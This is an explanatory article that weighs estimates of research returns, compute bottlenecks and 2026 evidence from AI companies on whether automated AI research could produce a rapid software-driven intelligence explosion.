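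According to the essay, science requires testing ideas in the real world, which takes time however clever the ideas are. This seriously limits progress in medicine or physics. AI experiments run on computers, so the corresponding limit on AI research is computing power. The essay's last argument is that nobody, however intelligent, can predict a chaotic world far ahead. This limits what an AI could achieve with its intelligence, but doesn't stop it from becoming more intelligent.

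AI's growth must end somewhere, but the essay gives no good reason to think it will end near human level. Human brains have to fit through the birth canal, and their neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second, but computers have neither restriction. Ord points out that an explosion could still stop well before the limits of intelligence, because of the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available data.

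### Estimates of r

Nobody has directly measured what happens when AI does all the research, so researchers estimate r from the period when people did it. Efficiency and research effort have both grown exponentially, so r is approximately the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If both triple each year, r is about 1.

Cunningham and colleagues choose an r of about 1. They estimate that research effort triples each year, because staff at leading companies grew two- or threefold a year and computing capacity grew about 3.3-fold. They also list several published estimates of efficiency growth, which would give quite different values of r.

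| Yearly gain in efficiency | r if research effort triples each year |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times (initial training, small models) | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times (initial training, largest models) | 0.8 |
| 3 times (initial training) | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times (all methods) | 1.1 |
| 10 times (all methods) | 2.1 |

The range includes both a clear fizzle and a rapid explosion. The figures for research effort are also uncertain, because they count staff rather than researchers and leave out AI's own contribution, which has recently grown fast. If effort grew more than threefold, every value of r in the table would be lower.

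Chan and colleagues use higher estimates of r. They report that Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at these levels and there were no other obstacles, AI progress would become ten times faster than today within about a year and a half of full automation.

The growth equation shows how much this depends on r. If doubling the number of researchers doubles the research done, the pace of progress is proportional to efficiency raised to the power 1 − 1/r. For progress to become ten times faster, efficiency has to rise 130-fold if r is 1.9 and a millionfold if r is 1.2. If efficiency starts out tripling each year, this would take about 1.7 years in the first case and 4.9 in the second. (Chan and colleagues' figure is shorter, presumably because they start from a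 faster pace.) With an r of 1.2, the tenfold speed-up could easily never happen, because efficiency might reach its limit before it had risen a millionfold.

There is also no reason to expect r to stay constant. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that AI researchers have already used up some of the easiest gains, such as removing duplicate text and balancing model size against the amount of training text. If r started at 1.5 and fell below 1 after efficiency rose a thousandfold, progress would speed up at first and then slow down.

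Cunningham and colleagues also cite Eth and Davidson, writing for Forethought, among others who found that progress would slow if the number of researchers stayed constant. An explosion therefore depends on AI adding to the research effort and on no other input running short.

### Computing for experiments

Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and other work outside the final training runs of its models. A million AI researchers might achieve little if they all had to wait for the same chips.

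*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, analyses this using the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily extra researchers can make up for a lack of compute. Suppose σ is 0.5 and researchers and compute are equally important at first. If compute stays fixed, even an infinite number of researchers would only double effective research. A software explosion would then require discoveries to make later ones so much easier that progress would explode even with a constant number of human researchers. The historical estimates suggest that discoveries don't have this effect.

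If σ is above 1, researchers can replace compute fairly easily, and an explosion only requires r to be above 1. If σ is exactly 1, an explosion is still possible, but r has to be above 1 divided by the researchers' share of the research input. With a share of a half, r would have to exceed 2. One estimate puts researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of training a model. If that were also their share of the research input, r would have to exceed 3, well above any of the estimates of r so far.

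The value of σ can't yet be determined from the data. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate it from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that a software explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in huge models, but researchers can already make some predictions from very small experiments, and AI might find ways to improve those predictions.

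A related problem is that some methods help only large models. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms improve an AI only up to a level set by its training compute. Automated research could then produce excellent algorithms that nobody had enough chips to use. Past progress favoured large models, but perhaps only because companies kept building larger ones and had little reason to look for methods that helped small ones.

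### Tasks that AI can't do

Human labour could also hold research back. If people still had to do 10% of the work, infinitely fast AI could speed up research only tenfold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* combines this limit with the usual analysis of r. For an explosion, AI has to keep getting more efficient, which adds research capacity, and keep learning new kinds of work, which shrinks the share that only people can do. Research can speed up only as fast as the slower of these allows.

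Cunningham and colleagues think temporary "growth spurts" are likely, because AI will be better at some parts of research than others. Suppose two stages of training each use half the compute, and AI can make only one of them more efficient. Even if that stage needed no compute at all, the total would only halve. Some improvements also have an obvious limit. If a program runs a chip at 50% of its maximum speed, research can make the program at most twice as fast on that chip.

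AI might also get much better at AI research without improving as quickly at other work. Progress could be fastest in fields where computers can check the results, such as programming and mathematics, and much slower elsewhere. The growth equation could then describe research software quite well while the rest of the economy changed gradually.

### The evidence of 2026

Cunningham and colleagues used data up to mid-2026 to test whether the feedback loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measured AI capability on the Epoch index and estimated that making algorithms about 2.7 times (a factor of e) more efficient adds 6.5 points. With an r of 1, progress speeds up without more people or chips if those 6.5 points make research more than 2.7 times as productive, which works out to a threshold of about 15% per point.

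The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and to meet the threshold over those 16 points, AI would have had to make research more than ten times as productive. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that AI makes them about four times as productive, or 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think that estimate is probably too high. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or 2% to 4% per point.

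The threshold may be too low. The 6.5-point estimate comes from comparing many different models, which tends to overstate the return to compute. Ho and colleagues' comparisons within the LLaMA families imply only about 4 points, which would raise the threshold to about 26% per point.

The gain per point could also have risen recently above its average since February 2025. If productivity doubled during the last four points alone, the recent gain would be 17% per point, above the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to be getting stronger. They say the gain in research productivity was large between GPT-4 and GPT-5 and much smaller between GPT-1 and GPT-2. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

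AI companies report rapid growth in their own use of AI for research and development. Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. Its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run AI for coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

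These figures measure activity rather than progress. An engineer who merges eight times as much code may not make eight times as many useful discoveries, and a company that uses 100 times as much AI may not get 100 times the benefit. Anthropic also used its own models to rate how much of the work AI had led.

Some tests come closer to measuring research skill. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview chose the next research step better than Anthropic's researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Leading models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem. But they still fail many complex debugging tasks, and GPT-6 fails some that experienced OpenAI researchers can complete. In a September 2026 post, *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, Naam interpreted the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat.

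If AI were already speeding up research dramatically, leading models should be improving faster than before, unless something else had slowed down. Progress on the Epoch index has been fairly steady since 2024, which is evidence against a large acceleration so far. It is weaker evidence about the next year, because companies developed the latest models before AI did as much of their research as it does now.

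Better data could narrow the range considerably. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies publish how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI, which would improve the estimates of r. They also propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much compute, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve almost nothing, a software explosion is unlikely even if AI can do all the work.
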